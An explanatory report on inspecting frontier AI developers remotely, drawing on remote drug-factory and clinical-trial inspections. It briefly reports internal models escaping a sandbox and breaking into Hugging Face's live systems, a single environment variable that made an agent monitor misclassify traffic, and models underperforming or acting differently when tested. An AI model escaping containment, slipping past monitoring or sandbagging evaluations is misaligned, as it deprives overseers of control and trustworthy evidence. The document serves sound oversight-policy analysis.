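# Can frontier AI developers be inspected without inspectors on site?

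## What an inspection of an AI developer has to establish

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. They make claims about their models, such as that a model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. They also make claims about their own conduct, such as that they monitor the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) working on their internal networks. Customers, governments and the public can check very little of this themselves because the companies hold most of the evidence.

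In an inspection, outsiders examine whether an organisation's claims are true and whether it follows the rules that apply to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls a rigorous version of this an "audit" and divides it into verification and evaluation. Verification determines whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Many writers on AI safety use "evaluation" more narrowly to mean a test of a model's capabilities or behaviour, which is one part of an inspection.

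Inspectors could do this work in the company's offices and data centres or from their own desks. A visit takes staff time on both sides and brings outsiders close to trade secrets. Remote inspection is easier to arrange and repeat, but it may give the company more control over what the inspector sees.

### What a developer holds

A developer's most sensitive assets are its model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission or safeguards. But the weights alone do not determine how a product behaves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which also includes the user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. The same model can be used in many systems with different risks,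 so an inspector has to know which system a claim is about.

There is also a good deal of evidence besides the model itself. It includes the training data and code, intermediate versions of the model saved during training (checkpoints), records of how the company divided its computing power between projects, and the company's own test results, with the prompts and scoring rules behind them. Logs record what users and internal agents did, security controls determine which employees can access the weights, and minutes and approvals show who decided that a model was fit for release. Staff also know things that nobody wrote down. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to most of this evidence, in proportion to the scope of the audit. They argue that risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance acting together, so an inspector who tests only one component can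 reach a wrong conclusion about the whole.

An inspection has to cover a developer's internal use of its models as well as its public products. Developers use their models, often before any public release, to write code, run experiments and test other models. In July 2026, internal OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An inspector who could examine only OpenAI's public products could not have seen the environment where this happened.

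### Five kinds of claim

An inspector may have to establish what a model can do, whether the released model is the one that outsiders tested, whether staff followed the company's safety procedures, whether the company protects its weights from theft, and whether it has declared every model and training run. Evidence that helps establish one of these often doesn't help with another.

Outsiders most often check claims about what a model can do. The evaluator gives the model tasks and scores the answers. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure is harder to interpret because the evaluator may have posed the task badly or the model may have performed below its real ability. Deeper access helps. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that researchers who could intervene in a model's internals have uncovered dangerous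 capabilities that tests of inputs and outputs missed.

A good test result gives little assurance if the company then releases a different system. Outside evaluators usually test a checkpoint before release, and the developer may then train it further, change its filters or connect it to new tools. These changes need not be dishonest. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access to reassess them, and they warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. An evaluator who sends questions over the internet cannot tell from the text of the answers alone which weights produced them. To show that the tested and released models are the same, the inspector needs separate evidence linking the two.

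Paperwork is weak evidence of whether staff followed safety procedures, because that depends on how people and machinery behaved over months. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes in its account of third-party assessments that documentation describes a safeguard's intended design and gives limited insight into its operation. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) caused the monitoring system to misclassify the agents' traffic, which made it much less likely that anyone would check it. METR thought the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.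 Even an accurate written description of the monitoring might not have revealed it.

To judge whether model weights are safe from theft, an inspector has to examine who can log in, what leaves the network, how the company guards its machines, and whether anyone would notice an intrusion. Looking for missing files would not reveal a theft, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. The inspection can itself weaken the developer's defences. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of giving outsiders access to models, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that persists after the work is over.

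The claim that nothing is missing may be the hardest to check. For the other four claims, the inspector starts from something the developer has disclosed, but an undeclared model is not on the list, and a company can train one for internal research without ever selling it. One way to look for hidden training is to account for the developer's computing power, because large training runs use a lot of it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. If declared training and customer traffic account for 60 million, any hidden run on those chips used at most the remaining 12 million. To rely on this limit, the inspector has to know the true number of chips, including any the company rents elsewhere, and have grounds for believing the figures for declared use.

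All five claims are also harder to establish if the inspector must allow for deliberate deception as well as honest error. Brundage and colleagues base a scale of assurance levels on this difference.

### Where inspectors stand and how much they see

Inspectors can work in three ways. In a remote inspection, they rely on documents, video, interviews or data access without visiting the site. Structured access gives outsiders controlled use of a model or system, so they can run agreed tests without receiving a copy. Most current testing of AI models works this way, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer send requests to another. In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit the developer's offices or data centre.

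Where inspectors work is separate from how much access they have to a model, so a site visit does not necessarily give them the deepest access. Evaluators distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, they can send the model questions and see only its answers. Grey-box access lets them see or change some of the model's internals, such as its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. White-box access gives them full use of the internals, and Hurel and colleagues also include the training data and development documents in their definition.

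An evaluator can get deep access to a model without visiting the developer, even from another country. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes white-box work through an API. The evaluator sends instructions, and the developer's machines run them on the model and send back the results, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This still carries some risk, because someone who sees enough activations and gradients (measures of how the model's output would shift if its numbers changed) may be able to reconstruct part of the model.

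Visiting a developer does not guarantee a thorough inspection either. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on site at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the visitors could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had so much material to review that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Visitors with less bargaining power might get only a slide presentation in a meeting room. Older inspection regimes also restrict inspectors' access. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, may go only to agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to the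 relevant systems.

Charnock and colleagues nevertheless favour visits. They propose "embedded assessments", in which evaluators get access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. They accept that evaluators could in theory have this access remotely, as remote employees do, but expect more from evaluators on site. Their main argument is that a developer can open more of its systems to someone using a company laptop in a supervised room than to someone logging in over the internet with credentials that a hacker might steal. If that were the only benefit, better security for remote connections could replace the visit. But they also argue that evaluators on site can compare what the company tells them with what they observe, and so notice omissions, which better remote security would not help them do. How much each benefit contributes to the value of a visit is largely an empirical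 question, and AI developers have hosted too few visits to settle it.

Evaluations so far have been mostly remote and shallow. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access through an API. A few collaborations with government institutes had involved deeper access, for instance to internal documents and to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

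### Who inspects now

No country has an established inspectorate for frontier AI. A small group of non-profits, companies and government institutes inspects developers, almost always with their agreement.

METR is the most prominent of the independent groups. It measures how far AI models can carry out substantial tasks by themselves, and it has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Irregular, a company, focuses on cybersecurity.

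The largest government effort is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was founded in 2023 and assessed 30 models in its first two years. Brundage and colleagues credit it and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release, which is decent evidence that testing without a full inspection catches real faults. However, AISI is not a regulator, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models. This arrangement proved fragile in autumn 2026. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. By October, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*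 (Butcher, 2026), the White House had dropped a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models.

The American body, until recently called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

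Newer bodies want to make testing more like financial auditing. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not evaluate themselves (Fortune, 2026). AVERI promotes auditing and plans pilots, but Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it was not trying to be "the auditors exactly". Demand for auditors may soon exceed supply, because six companies have promised the White House to each hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

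It is unclear who will take those jobs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. METR, one of those evaluators, replies that it takes no money from the developers. People in the field add that the field has always been small, and that former employees of the developers are well placed to judge the models. Large contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems for clients, so the choice may end up being between specialists with ties to the industry and generalists who know less about frontier models.

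### Why compare AI developers with drug makers

AI inspectors could learn from on-site inspections of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers, but drug regulation is a particularly useful comparison because the same agencies have applied the same rules to the same kinds of site both in person and remotely. When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped most travel in 2020, drug regulators could not reach many of the sites they were responsible for, so they asked for records, held video calls and watched streamed tours. They later largely went back to visits. AI has no comparable record, since hardly anyone has inspected a developer thoroughly by either method.

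The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the regulator that appears most often in this history, decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States and inspects the factories that supply it, many of them abroad. Its inspectors check whether factories follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making drugs of consistent quality. These include rules on the cleanliness of rooms, the condition of equipment, the testing of ingredients and the records workers keep for each batch. Good clinical practice (GCP) is the equivalent for trials on people. It requires researchers to obtain patients' consent, protect their safety, follow the trial plan and record the data faithfully. A GCP inspector may compare the results a company submitted with the hospital's own notes on the same patients.

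Factory inspections and clinical trial inspections both have counterparts at an AI developer. A factory inspector checking whether workers followed the written procedure for every batch has much the same problem as an AI inspector checking whether staff reviewed every alarm from the monitoring system. Clinical trials are perhaps the closer match, because the product of a trial is data. An inspector checking whether a developer reported its test results honestly has to trace a published number back to the original record, as a trial inspector does.

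The comparison is weaker in other places. Unlike a tablet, a model may perform differently when it is being tested. Drug factories also hold nothing quite like a model's weights, which a thief can copy in full and run elsewhere. And drug inspectors have legal powers and detailed rules that developed over decades, partly in response to disasters. American law required approval before sale only after a toxic medicine, elixir sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. Inspectors of AI developers have far fewer settled standards to apply, and often have to measure a company against its own safety policies.

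## Remote inspection of drug factories

In fiscal 2019, the last full year before the pandemic, FDA investigators carried out 1,671 inspections of drug factories, 977 of them abroad. In fiscal 2021 (October 2020 to September 2021), they carried out 365, 59 of them abroad. Inspections in India, which has more factories making drugs for the American market than any other foreign country, fell from 305 to nine. These figures come from *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

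The FDA does several kinds of factory inspection, and the pandemic affected some more than others. In a preapproval inspection, investigators check that a factory can make a new drug as the company's application describes, and that the data in the application are genuine. Surveillance inspections are routine checks on factories whose drugs are already on sale. For-cause inspections follow up a specific concern, such as a consumer complaint or a sign of contamination. After March 2020, the agency prioritized some preapproval and for-cause inspections over surveillance inspections. It replaced some of the missed visits with reports from foreign regulators who had visited the factories, remote reviews of records, and live video.

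### Reviewing records

In a remote records review, the FDA demands documents from a factory and examines them without a visit. Congress gave the agency this power in 2012, but it made little use of it before the pandemic. One early use was to request records from ten factories that its investigators would not routinely visit because of travel warnings.

The request may cover everything an investigator would normally read during a visit, or only a single test. The company sends the files by email or through a file-sharing platform. An investigator then checks them against the manufacturing rules and writes back with questions, sometimes over several rounds. Since mid-2021 the agency has routinely sent the company a list of the deficiencies it found. It can use the results to decide on a drug application, arrange a visit or take action against the company.

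If the records are honest, they can show an investigator that a company skipped a required test or never looked into a failed batch. They are much weaker evidence about the state of the building, because a room can be visibly dirty even when its cleaning log has been signed every day of the year.

The FDA carried out nearly 600 records reviews in fiscal 2021, more than the number of inspections it did that year. It used the reviews to collect information it would normally have gathered on a visit. About half concerned American factories. The number of reviews fell once visits resumed, and in the next two years more than two-thirds concerned foreign factories, most often in China and India. GAO notes that the reviews were not equivalent to inspections. The FDA used them to help decide on drug applications and to set the scope of later visits.

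The agency also sent narrower requests in response to specific dangers. In 2020 it found a sharp increase in hand sanitizers that were labeled as containing ethanol but tested positive for contaminants such as methanol, which is toxic when absorbed through the skin and can kill if swallowed. It sent sanitizer makers about 700 requests for records that would show whether they were testing for contaminants. It sent about 170 more to makers of oral liquids such as cough medicine, because contamination of such products with the toxic chemicals diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol had been linked to over 300 deaths in other countries, mostly of young children. When contaminated eye drops blinded some patients in 2023, it wrote to two companies it had never inspected that made similar products.

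Some companies did not reply, or sent inadequate answers. The FDA sent warning letters, which threaten enforcement if a company does not correct its violations. It also placed manufacturers on import alert, which allows officials to detain their products at the border. These reviews helped keep potentially contaminated drugs out of the country without anyone visiting a factory. GAO does not report how many of the roughly 870 requests about sanitizers and oral liquids led to such action, so no success rate can be calculated.

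The narrow requests had advantages that a general inspection by post would lack. The question was simple (does the company test for this contaminant?), and the company was legally required to answer and faced consequences if it didn't. In the sanitizer case, the FDA also had laboratory results from the products themselves, so it knew something was wrong without relying on the paperwork. A company that had never done the test would have had to admit it, ignore the request or forge the result.

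Broad requests worked less well. All six industry groups that GAO interviewed said companies had struggled to understand what the FDA wanted and why. Three said companies might send a large volume of records in the hope that some would satisfy the request. Of the ten current and former FDA investigators whom GAO interviewed, three called the volume of records a challenge, and three had received the wrong documents. The industry groups and four of the investigators said a phone call or video meeting would make reviews more efficient. But a conversation would turn a compulsory records review into a voluntary evaluation.

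### Inspecting by live video

In a live video inspection, which the FDA calls a remote interactive evaluation, investigators interview staff by video call, read documents on a shared screen and watch a streamed tour of the factory. The FDA did only nine for human drug factories in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. All nine factories were abroad. Each inspection related to a drug application or a request for emergency authorisation, so the companies had a strong reason to cooperate.

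The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM) certifies the quality of active ingredients, the substances that produce a medicine's effect. Most of the factories it inspects are in India and China. When travel stopped, it asked for volunteers for a pilot of remote inspections among factories that it had already inspected and that had good records. It chose Indian companies because the time difference from Europe was manageable.

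Inspectors and company staff first held preparatory calls and a dry run to test the connection in every area the inspectors wanted to see. The company uploaded documents to a secure EDQM server, and the inspectors read more of them in advance than they would have before an on-site inspection. The inspection alternated between reviewing documents and touring the factory. Staff put paper records under a document camera and carried a phone, tablet or head-mounted camera through the factory, using devices that could not ignite flammable vapours. The inspectors ran two conferencing programs in case one failed and so that they could work in parallel. Afterwards EDQM followed its usual procedure, with a list of deficiencies from the inspectors, a plan of corrections from the company and a final report.

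*EDQM's Real Time Remote Inspections* (Baccarelli, 2021) reports on the first three factories inspected. Each inspection took five or six days of about six hours, and inspectors found deficiencies at all three. The picture from the head-mounted camera was very good, but it dropped out briefly in small rooms with many walls. Inspectors had trouble reading computer screens and handwritten records through a camera. In noisy areas, the person wearing the camera couldn't hear the inspectors' instructions. The battery lasted about two and a half hours.

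The FDA had similar trouble because some parts of factories had no Wi-Fi, and thick walls or machinery interfered with the signal elsewhere. Better equipment can solve most of these problems. Baccarelli suggested two cheap fixes, carrying a spare battery and photographing any screen that the video could not capture.

Even with better equipment, the company still controls the camera. FDA officials told GAO that investigators could see only what the factory showed them, so they could not be certain they had a complete view of its operations. An investigator on site can open an unmarked door or go back to look at something again. On a video tour, the investigator has to ask, and the request shows the company what the investigator suspects. If the connection then drops, the investigator cannot easily tell whether the employee holding the camera cut it deliberately. The FDA could not penalise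 a company for refusing to point the camera at a particular machine, though it could act if the company stopped an investigator on site from photographing that machine.

Regulators have tried several ways to reduce the company's control over what inspectors see. *MHRA Remote Inspection Strategies* (Walker, 2021) reports that British inspectors sometimes watched a site's closed-circuit cameras, including through remote access. Some regulators asked local government officials to carry a camera while inspectors abroad directed them.

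In a pilot in Ohio, the inspectors filmed the factory themselves. In March 2022, two former FDA investigators carried out a one-day mock inspection of a factory belonging to Hikma, a maker of generic drugs, wearing a mixed-reality headset, which overlays digital images on the wearer's view. Staff from several African regulators and the World Health Organization watched the headset's video stream and sent questions by text. *Evaluation of a Pilot* (Baker, Cathey and Auclair, 2023), which the two investigators co-wrote, reports that the picture was clear on strong Wi-Fi and poor through a mobile hotspot. The observers complained about connectivity and battery life, and documents were hard to read through the headset. Of the five who answered a survey, three called the technology useful. Several had taken part in earlier virtual audits led by company staff, and they preferred having a regulator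 on site to lead the tour.

This was an easy test of remote inspection because the factory had volunteered, had already checked its Wi-Fi for an earlier virtual audit and faced no penalty. Baker and colleagues also did not compare what the observers noticed with what the people in the building noticed. The design deals with the problem of camera control by sending an inspector to the factory, so it reduces the number of regulators who have to travel to each site but still requires a visit.

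AI inspectors would face the same problem whenever a developer's employee shares a screen and runs the searches, because the inspector sees the results of the queries the employee types, on the system the employee has opened. Read-only access to the system would remove much of this problem. Drug regulators regard direct access to records as the norm, though some companies were nervous about granting it remotely.

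### What inspectors could not do from a distance

In November 2021, the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA) published *Reflections on the regulatory experience of remote approaches to GCP and GMP*, which drew on the experience of regulators from Europe, North America, Asia and elsewhere. The paper concluded that technology could not replicate several important inspection techniques.

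Inspectors on site notice a damaged ceiling in passing, but on video they had to direct the camera operator to it with detailed instructions. They could not walk up to a maze of pipes and point at a possible dead leg, a stretch where water stands still and can become contaminated. They could not smell anything, and might not hear an alarm or a machine running badly. Based on its experience of visits, the group also doubted whether inspectors would have spotted some important features of a site's design by video alone.

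Inspectors also found it harder in remote interviews to see that someone was nervous or evasive. They often waited longer for answers, which gave staff time to prepare and made it harder to judge whether people knew their own procedures or had just looked them up. ICMRA noted that people off camera might be listening to an interview, or that someone might be censoring the replies. When staff took longer to produce a document, inspectors were less sure where it had come from and whether anyone had tampered with it.

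Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had unusually wide experience of remote inspection. Its *Inspectors grounded* (2021) reports more than 750 remote inspections in the first year of lockdown. That figure covers every kind of inspection the agency does, including those of clinical trials and distributors, so the number of factories was smaller. Walker, a manager in the inspectorate, counted 670 by the end of January 2021 and said that inspectors had made critical findings, the most serious kind, across the different types of inspection. This is good evidence that remote inspections can expose serious faults. But Walker also said that they often had a narrower scope than visits, and that the agency's statements covered only the areas its inspectors had reviewed.

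Walker listed data integrity, meaning whether records are complete and unaltered, as difficult to inspect virtually, and warned of a greater risk that "disreputable" companies would edit information. Inspectors rely heavily on audit trails, the automatic logs of who created, changed or deleted a record and when. ICMRA describes three ways to examine these remotely: a shared screen, data retrieved on a separate computer, or an audit trail that the company exports and sends. It prefers the shared screen. With an exported file, the inspector has to trust that nobody removed entries before the company sent it.

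Remote work may have been better than a visit for analysing laboratory data. Some regulators bought the software that laboratories use for chromatography, a technique for separating a sample into its components to measure them, and analysed the companies' data on their own computers. Doing this on site can take up a large part of a visit. An inspector with the raw data and the tools to analyse it also depends much less on the company's account of the results. ICMRA cautioned, however, that few of its members had tried the approach.

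Remote inspection therefore loses more at sites where there is more to watch. ICMRA ranked sites by "observational complexity". Those near the top included factories that handle very potent ingredients on shared equipment and those that do aseptic manufacturing, in which workers must keep a product sterile throughout because it is not sterilised at the end. Sites that only put finished medicines into their outer packaging ranked much lower. The offices of importers who contract out all their physical work ranked lowest, and ICMRA found them generally suitable for remote inspection. The ranking also depended on what inspectors were checking. They could easily check remotely whether a company had corrected its quality records as promised, but checking a promised improvement in aseptic technique required close observation.

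Most of an AI developer's evidence is digital, so many of its claims would be easier to check remotely. The physical condition of a building matters little when checking whether a company reported its test results honestly. However, inspectors would have just as much reason to worry about rehearsed answers and altered records, and better cameras would not reduce those doubts.

### What remote inspection missed

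To measure what remote inspectors miss, regulators would have to inspect the same factories remotely and in person within a short time, using separate teams unaware of each other's findings. No such comparison for drug factories appears to have been published. The remote inspections described so far show that inspectors can find faults from a distance, but not how many they missed.

EDQM came fairly close to having the necessary material, because its inspectors had visited all the pilot factories before. But its published accounts give only an overall verdict. Baccarelli said the remote inspections were not equivalent to visits, though they could confirm earlier compliance. Since EDQM had picked volunteers with good records, the pilot could not have shown whether video would expose a bad factory whose managers wanted to hide something.

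The FDA visited some factories after reviewing their records, including factories it had placed on import alert because of those reviews. These visits provide little evidence about problems the reviews missed, because the agency already had grounds for concern about the factories it chose. Full inspections of factories whose records had looked satisfactory would be more informative, but GAO gives no results for such a group.

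The nearest thing to a formal trial of remote inspection took place at drug warehouses. *Assessments of the quality systems of pharmaceutical distributors* (Bourasseau, Lavergne and Ravinetto, 2021) tested remote assessment at four distributors in a low- or middle-income country. An expert worked by video while a trained local facilitator with no ties to the distributor handled the camera. The expert scored the information for completeness, clarity and accuracy, giving it 10.2 out of 12 overall, with 10.1 for warehouse tours and 10.4 for documents. However, the expert was scoring evidence from their own assessments, and "accuracy" meant how reliable the information seemed. Two of the distributors had earlier been audited on site, but those auditors had used different forms, so the results could not be compared. The paper calls for future studies to assess the same distributor both remotely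 and on site.

Without a direct comparison, people have relied on the impressions of those involved, which conflict. The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), which represents research-based drug companies, surveys its members about inspections every year. In the survey for 2020, more than 90% of companies said they had seen no change in the number or type of inspectors' observations, and *GMP/GDP Inspections* (Rönninger, Kurz and Raya, 2021) concluded that oversight had remained consistent.

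This result is weaker than it looks. The survey covered all inspections in 2020, including in-person visits before and during the pandemic, so it did not isolate the remote ones. Most respondents were large companies, which may have had few serious problems to find. If a remote inspector overlooked a fault, the company could report it in the survey only if it had noticed the fault itself, and even then it had little reason to mention it.

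All ten current and former FDA investigators GAO interviewed preferred site visits to remote assessments, except in limited circumstances such as an application from a factory with a good record. FDA officials agreed that remote assessments did not allow a full examination of manufacturing practices. Other regulators held much the same view. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that most of the health officials at a pharmaceutical industry webinar during the pandemic thought visits were much better at uncovering violations.

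GAO interviewed only ten investigators and did not choose them to represent all investigators. They may also favour on-site inspection because they trained in it. But they had a personal reason to like remote work, since FDA officials called travel the biggest cause of resignations among investigators. Five of those interviewed described travel as a challenge, and one had been assaulted on a foreign trip. They still preferred to go, so their opinion deserves some weight on this question, and more than the company survey. However, it is only an opinion about what a visit adds, and it includes no estimate of how many faults inspectors miss without one.

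The FDA's figures on inspection results do not clearly supply that estimate. The share of inspections classified as "official action indicated", the agency's most serious category, rose from 13% in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021. This category means that the faults are bad enough to justify regulatory action. The rise could mean that factories deteriorated while inspectors were away, or that remote methods let problems through, but it is not enough to establish either.

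But the figures describe in-person visits, and the FDA had changed which factories it visited. In fiscal 2021 it made more for-cause inspections, which begin with some sign of trouble, than routine ones. Such a shift can raise the overall rate of serious findings even if no factory gets worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of routine visits and 40% of for-cause visits end in the most serious category. The overall rate is 13% if one visit in ten is for cause, and 30% if two in three are. FDA documents explain the real increase in a similar way.

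The totals fit this account. Investigators recorded about 217 serious results in 2019 (13% of 1,671 inspections) and about 110 in 2021 (30% of 365). That decline doesn't show that standards were good, because investigators visited far fewer factories in 2021. When routine visits picked up again, the rate fell back to about its pre-pandemic level in fiscal 2023, which is better evidence against a widespread decline in standards, though not conclusive. It doesn't test remote inspection, because nobody has matched the factories visited in 2023 with those that the FDA had reviewed only on paper.

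### Time, travel and current practice

Remote inspection generally did not reduce the time spent inspecting. MHRA was surprised that its remote inspections took longer than visits, because inspectors could not get immediate answers to their questions or "dig around". ICMRA found that remote inspections were spread over more days but involved about the same amount of inspecting. FDA officials told GAO that a remote assessment took about as long as the inspection it replaced, excluding travel time.

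Shorter working days explain part of the difference. In EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2022 Data* (2023), companies said a day of on-site inspection lasts eight to ten hours and a day of live video four to six. At the midpoints of those ranges, 36 hours of work would take four days on site and just over seven by video. Time zones often shorten the day further. FDA staff inspected Asian factories in the middle of the night, and the European inspectors in the Indian pilot all preferred a day or two of jet lag to a week of very early mornings.

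Remote inspection mainly saves travel, which takes FDA investigators considerable time. One spent 41 hours in transit to reach an inspection in China. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the agency hired 105 investigators into its general pool of about 230 posts and lost 105. It did 36% fewer inspections in fiscal 2023 than in 2019, partly because it lacked staff. Officials thought that remote work might persuade more people to stay. However, the same investigators would have to do much of the remote work, and the agency preferred to spend their hours on routine inspections rather than remote assessments.

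The FDA kept its remote tools for particular jobs. It told GAO that it would not routinely replace surveillance inspections with records reviews unless travel became difficult again. It would still use the reviews to decide whether a factory needed a visit, to investigate suspected violations and to support decisions on new drugs. It also planned to request records before some foreign inspections so that investigators would know where to look when they arrived. It planned to use live video more widely for applications from factories with good track records.

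In June 2025 the FDA issued its final guidance on "remote regulatory assessments", its term for records reviews and live video. Under the guidance, these assessments are not inspections, and live video remains voluntary. In a January 2024 draft, the agency had addressed some of the companies' complaints by promising to explain what records it wanted and why, and to tell a company when its assessment was over.

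Other regulators have also kept the remote tools but use them less. EDQM made live video a permanent option after its pilot ended in 2021. Certificates from the pilot carried a remark that the inspection had been a "distant assessment", so anyone relying on one could see that no inspector had visited the site (EDQM, 2022). The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an international body of inspectorates, has since issued common recommendations for remote and hybrid assessments (Citeline, *PIC/S Sets Global Standards For Remote GMP Inspections*). Six of the seven foreign regulators that GAO interviewed had used live video during the pandemic, and all six cut back when travel resumed.

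By 2025 live video had almost disappeared from the inspections that large drug companies reported. EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) calls on-site inspection "the norm" and real-time remote inspection "not relevant currently". Inspectors were physically present for about 95% of inspections in their own countries. For inspections abroad the share was about 75%, up from roughly half in 2022. Inspections by document alone fell from 111 in 2024 to 36 in 2025. The survey misses many document-only inspections, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but EFPIA's members have lobbied for fewer foreign visits and would have had no reason to exaggerate their return.

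Regulators also avoid some trips by relying on each other's inspections, though a trusted inspector still has to visit the factory. The FDA used reports from European inspectors in place of about 100 of its own inspections in fiscal 2019 and almost 200 in fiscal 2023. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom told GAO that they used other regulators' results in most of their decisions about foreign factories.

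## Remote inspection of clinical trials

Inspectors usually examine a clinical trial after it has ended. By then nobody can correct what went wrong, so their main job is to decide whether the regulator can trust the data. Much of that data is stored in electronic systems that an inspector could in principle access from anywhere, so trials seem better suited to remote inspection than factories.

Clinical trials are spread over many more places than drug manufacturing is. A sponsor, usually a drug company, oversees the trial, often with a contractor's help. Doctors at dozens or hundreds of hospitals and clinics treat the patients and record the results. The FDA keeps no full register of these doctors. One partial database lists over 350,000 of them, according to GAO's *Clinical Research* (2024), compared with about 4,800 drug factories. For each new drug, the agency generally picks three to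 five doctors to inspect.

### Following one number

Trial inspectors trace data from the original record, through every transfer and calculation, to the trial report. *Conduct of remote inspections* (Wakelin-Smith and Vinter, 2021) is a first-hand account of how Britain's MHRA did this remotely during the pandemic.

Suppose a trial measures how much of a drug is in a patient's blood two hours after a dose. A nurse gives the drug, draws the blood and writes both times in the patient's record. The clinic labels the tube, freezes it and sends it to a laboratory, where an instrument analyses the sample and saves a raw file. Software calculates the drug's concentration from that file. The laboratory sends the figure to the sponsor, whose statisticians combine it with many others for the trial report.

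The nurse's note is the hardest of these records to check remotely. In many countries, privacy law or hospital policy stops outsiders from opening identifiable medical records over the internet. The hospital can black out the identifying details, but this takes staff time. ICMRA reported that inspectors sometimes narrowed an inspection to avoid asking for these redactions. If the notes are on paper, someone also has to scan them, and the inspector cannot search the rest of the file for pages that were not sent.

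Regulators also did not always think they could remotely verify a sample's chain of custody (who held it, where and when) or check how a laboratory labelled its tubes. If staff swapped two tubes, every later record could report the test results correctly but attribute them to the wrong patient.

Wakelin-Smith and Vinter found many laboratory instruments with no network connection, so an outside inspector could not connect to them remotely. Some laboratories also kept equipment logbooks on paper. But a remote inspector can check raw files thoroughly if the laboratory can copy and send them. MHRA, like some other regulators, owns copies of the laboratories' analytical software, so its inspectors can recalculate the concentration themselves.

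The step from the laboratory's result to the company's submission is the easiest to check, because the regulator can get copies of both. Ou (2024), who reviews such studies at the FDA, gives an example in *Remote Regulatory Assessments (RRAs)*. In a study supporting a biological drug, remote reviewers found 36 samples, about 1% of the data, that the submission reported as below the lowest concentration the method could reliably measure, although the laboratory's records put them above it. The FDA asked the company for an explanation and accepted it, so the discrepancy was probably harmless. But nobody could have found it by reading the submission alone.

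In some trials the first record is also electronic. For example, a patient may wear a sensor that sends its readings straight to a database. *FDA's Use of Alternative Approaches to Evaluate GCP Compliance* (Gebbia, 2024) explains that the FDA does not intend to inspect the sensor if the readings go securely into permanent storage under the sponsor's plan. The agency treats the first permanent database as the original record. An inspector can then trace a reading entirely by computer, although the database cannot show whether the right patient was wearing the sensor.

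An AI developer's published test score is more like the sensor reading than the nurse's note. The questions, answers and scores are all computer files, so an inspector could recalculate the published score remotely, but would still need separate evidence of which model gave the answers.

### The British inspectors' account

MHRA was better prepared than most regulators when the pandemic stopped travel. Its inspectors had often spent the first day of a trial inspection in their own office, reading data they had requested in advance, to make the most of their time on site. In 2020 they moved the rest of the work online and used Microsoft Teams to share files, interview staff and exchange messages. They asked for direct access to a laboratory's systems and, where they could not get it, viewed the systems through a shared screen.

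Wakelin-Smith and Vinter report that these inspections produced significant findings, and that inspectors had no serious trouble reaching staff, data or documents. As at factories, remote inspection took a little longer than a visit. The inspectors otherwise worked much as they would on site, except that they mostly spoke to people in scheduled calls and could not casually ask someone a quick question in person. The two inspectors thought remote work best for narrow tasks, such as reviewing data, following up a known problem or checking that a company had made promised corrections.

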